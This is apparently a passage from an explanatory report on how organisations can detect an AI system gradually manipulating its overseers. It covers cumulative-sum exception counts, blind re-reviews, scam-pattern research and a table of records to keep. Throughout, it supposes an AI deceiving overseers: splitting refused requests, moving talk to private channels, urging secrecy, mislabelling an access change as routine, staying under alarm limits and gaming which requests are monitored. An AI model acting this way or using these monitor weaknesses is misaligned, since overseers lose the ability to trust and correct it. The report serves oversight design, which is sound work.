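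OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect abusive language, so they also missed the obvious scams. Llama Guard has categories for crime and did well when a message contained a threat or a demand. But most messages in a romance-baiting scam are friendly, and none of these is harmful on its own. The test covered only first contact and the building of trust, not the final stage, when the scammer asks for money. The filters might have flagged something there, although by then the target would already trust the scammer.

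Longer conversations also produce more false alarms. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of conversations that were about 280 messages long, or roughly one false alarm per 1,300 messages. At that rate, an overseer who exchanged 15 messages a day with an honest system for five months would have about a 70% chance of triggering the filter at least once.

Gressel and colleagues recommend software that tracks a whole conversation and looks for a pattern, such as intimacy that grows quickly and then turns to money. They did not build or test it. The idea is promising because the pattern is visible in the order of events even when each message is innocent. An AI system at work might similarly respond to an overseer's refusal by making several smaller requests, each containing part of what the overseer refused. An AI model from a different developer could read five months of messages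 in minutes and look for such sequences.

### Adding up small changes

An organisation can also look for gradual change without reading any messages, by counting something every week. Factories have used such methods since the 1950s to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. One of them, the *cumulative sum*, is a running total of how far each week's count exceeds the normal level.

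Suppose the organisation counts exceptions, meaning the times an overseer lets an AI system do something that the written rules would normally forbid. The running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the number of exceptions in week t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the previous week's total, which starts at zero. The baseline, μ (mu), is the normal weekly number. The allowance, k, is a small amount that the organisation ignores each week so that trivial increases don't add up to an alarm. The total never falls below zero, because otherwise a system could behave well for months and those quiet weeks would offset a later rise in exceptions.

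Suppose an overseer normally grants 4 exceptions a week, and the number then grows by 0.5 a week. The organisation sets k at 0.5 and investigates when the total exceeds 4. The counts below are averages, so some aren't whole numbers.

| Week | Exceptions | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
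| 5 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 (alarm) |
| 6 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 |

The alarm goes off in week 5, when the overseer has granted 6.5 exceptions. A simpler rule that raises an alarm when a single week reaches 8 exceptions would not have gone off until week 8.

Real counts jump around from week to week. If exceptions occur independently and at random, both rules will raise a false alarm about once every 19 or 20 weeks when nothing has changed. A week that is busy by chance will also often trigger the simpler rule early, so both rules would take about four and a half weeks on average to detect the growth in the table, and the three-week advantage largely disappears.

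The cumulative sum is more useful for smaller changes and stricter alarms. With 40 overseers, one false alarm per overseer every 19 weeks means about two a week for the organisation. Suppose the organisation raises both limits so that each overseer causes a false alarm only about once in 120 weeks. The cumulative sum must then exceed 9.5 to raise an alarm, and the single-week limit becomes 10. If an overseer's exceptions rise from 4 a week to 5 and stay there, the cumulative sum raises an alarm after about 15 weeks on average, and the single-week limit after about 31.

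The baseline has to come from before the influence began. If the organisation starts counting only after exceptions have settled at 10 a week, 10 looks normal and no alarm goes off. Updating the baseline too often causes the same problem. If μ is the average of the previous four weeks, and exceptions grow by 0.2 a week, each week's count exceeds that average by only 0.5, which the allowance cancels. The overseer could go from 4 exceptions a week to more than 14 in a year without setting off an alarm. With a fixed baseline of 4, the same growth would raise an alarm in week 9.

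The best time to measure a baseline for an overseer's standards is before they start working with the system. The organisation could ask each new overseer to decide on 50 sample requests, and then on a comparable set every few months. This measures changes in the overseer's standards directly, because the sample requests come from other people and contain none of the system's persuasion.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. A newcomer who learns which rules are outdated will grant more exceptions, as will someone whose workload has doubled. Counting exceptions per 100 requests corrects for the workload but not the learning. An alarm should therefore lead to a review of the history instead of an accusation, especially since real manipulation is probably rare and most alarms will be false.

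The count also treats all exceptions equally, although one can do more harm than a hundred others. The last approval in the hospital example might not have counted as an exception, because it was labelled routine tidying. The organisation could give more weight to exceptions that widen access, and classify each change by what it does to the software. A system that knew the limits could also stay just below them. Staying below them would at least slow it down, but the organisation should still keep the settings out of its reach.

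### Telling persuasion from good reasons

Overseers should change their minds when an AI system gives them good reasons, so the organisation needs a way to tell whether the reasons were good. It could ask the overseer to record a decision based only on the facts of a request before reading the system's arguments, then compare that decision with the final one. Later, in a *blind re-review*, someone who has had no contact with the system could judge the same request without seeing the system's arguments or the overseer's decision.

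Suppose that in the first month the hospital engineer wants to refuse 20 requests but approves 6 of them after reading the system's explanations. Blind reviewers agree that 5 of those 6 were safe to approve. In the fifth month she again wants to refuse 20 but approves 12, and the reviewers still support only 5. She is persuaded twice as often, and the extra approvals look like mistakes, so she has probably become easier to persuade. If the reviewers had supported 11 of the 12, the likelier explanation would be that the system had learned to propose better changes.

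The reviewers need the relevant facts, such as error logs and test results, and should get them from the original records. Without these facts, they may reject a good change because they don't know what was wrong. They should also read some complete histories. With 40 overseers, a reviewer who read two histories a week would read them all in 20 weeks, a little less than the five months the deception took at the hospital.

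### What to record about overseers

The table lists records that could reveal gradual manipulation. "Experiment" means researchers used the measure in a study of people and AI. "Fraud cases" means victims, fraudsters or the authorities have described something similar in real frauds. "Reasoning" means the measure makes sense but has no direct evidence. None of these measures has been shown in tests to catch an AI system that was manipulating its overseers.

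| What to record | Possible warning sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's decision before reading the system's case | More refusals turn into approvals, and later checks don't support the change | Experiment: Jones and colleagues compared students' answers before and after they talked to a misleading AI adviser |
| Exceptions per 100 requests for each overseer | The cumulative sum passes its limit | Reasoning: the method comes from manufacturing |
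| Every permission that the system holds, and every refusal | The system obtains something that an overseer has refused | Reasoning, with some support from Operation Atlantic, which looked for people who had granted dangerous permissions |
| Where each discussion took place | A request moves from the shared queue to a private channel | Fraud cases: insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they moved promising targets to encrypted apps, out of reach of the platforms' safeguards |
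| Requests to keep something quiet or skip a reviewer | A single instance | Fraud cases: scammers urged secrecy on all 26 victims whom Oak and Shafiq interviewed |
| Blind re-reviews of past approvals | Reviewers reject a growing share of what an overseer approved | Fraud cases: most of the people whom agents notified in Level Up didn't know they were victims, though agents also had information that the victims lacked |
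| Requests and explanations across the whole team | Several overseers get the same unexplained request, or different reasons for it | Fraud cases: the record of one fraud helped to stop the $6 million transfer from Oregon |

Private channels and secrecy are the easiest to start with. The organisation can ban its AI systems from using either, and then a single breach is worth investigating without a baseline or statistics. Measures that depend on rates need several months of data, and they work only if the organisation starts collecting it before it has reason to suspect anything.

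Written judgements take the overseer the most time. At one minute each, they would take someone with 25 requests a day almost half an hour. Writing them for five randomly chosen requests a day would take five minutes and still produce about 100 comparisons a month. The overseer should learn which five only when the requests arrive, and the AI system should never find out, or it could save its most persuasive explanations for the other 20.
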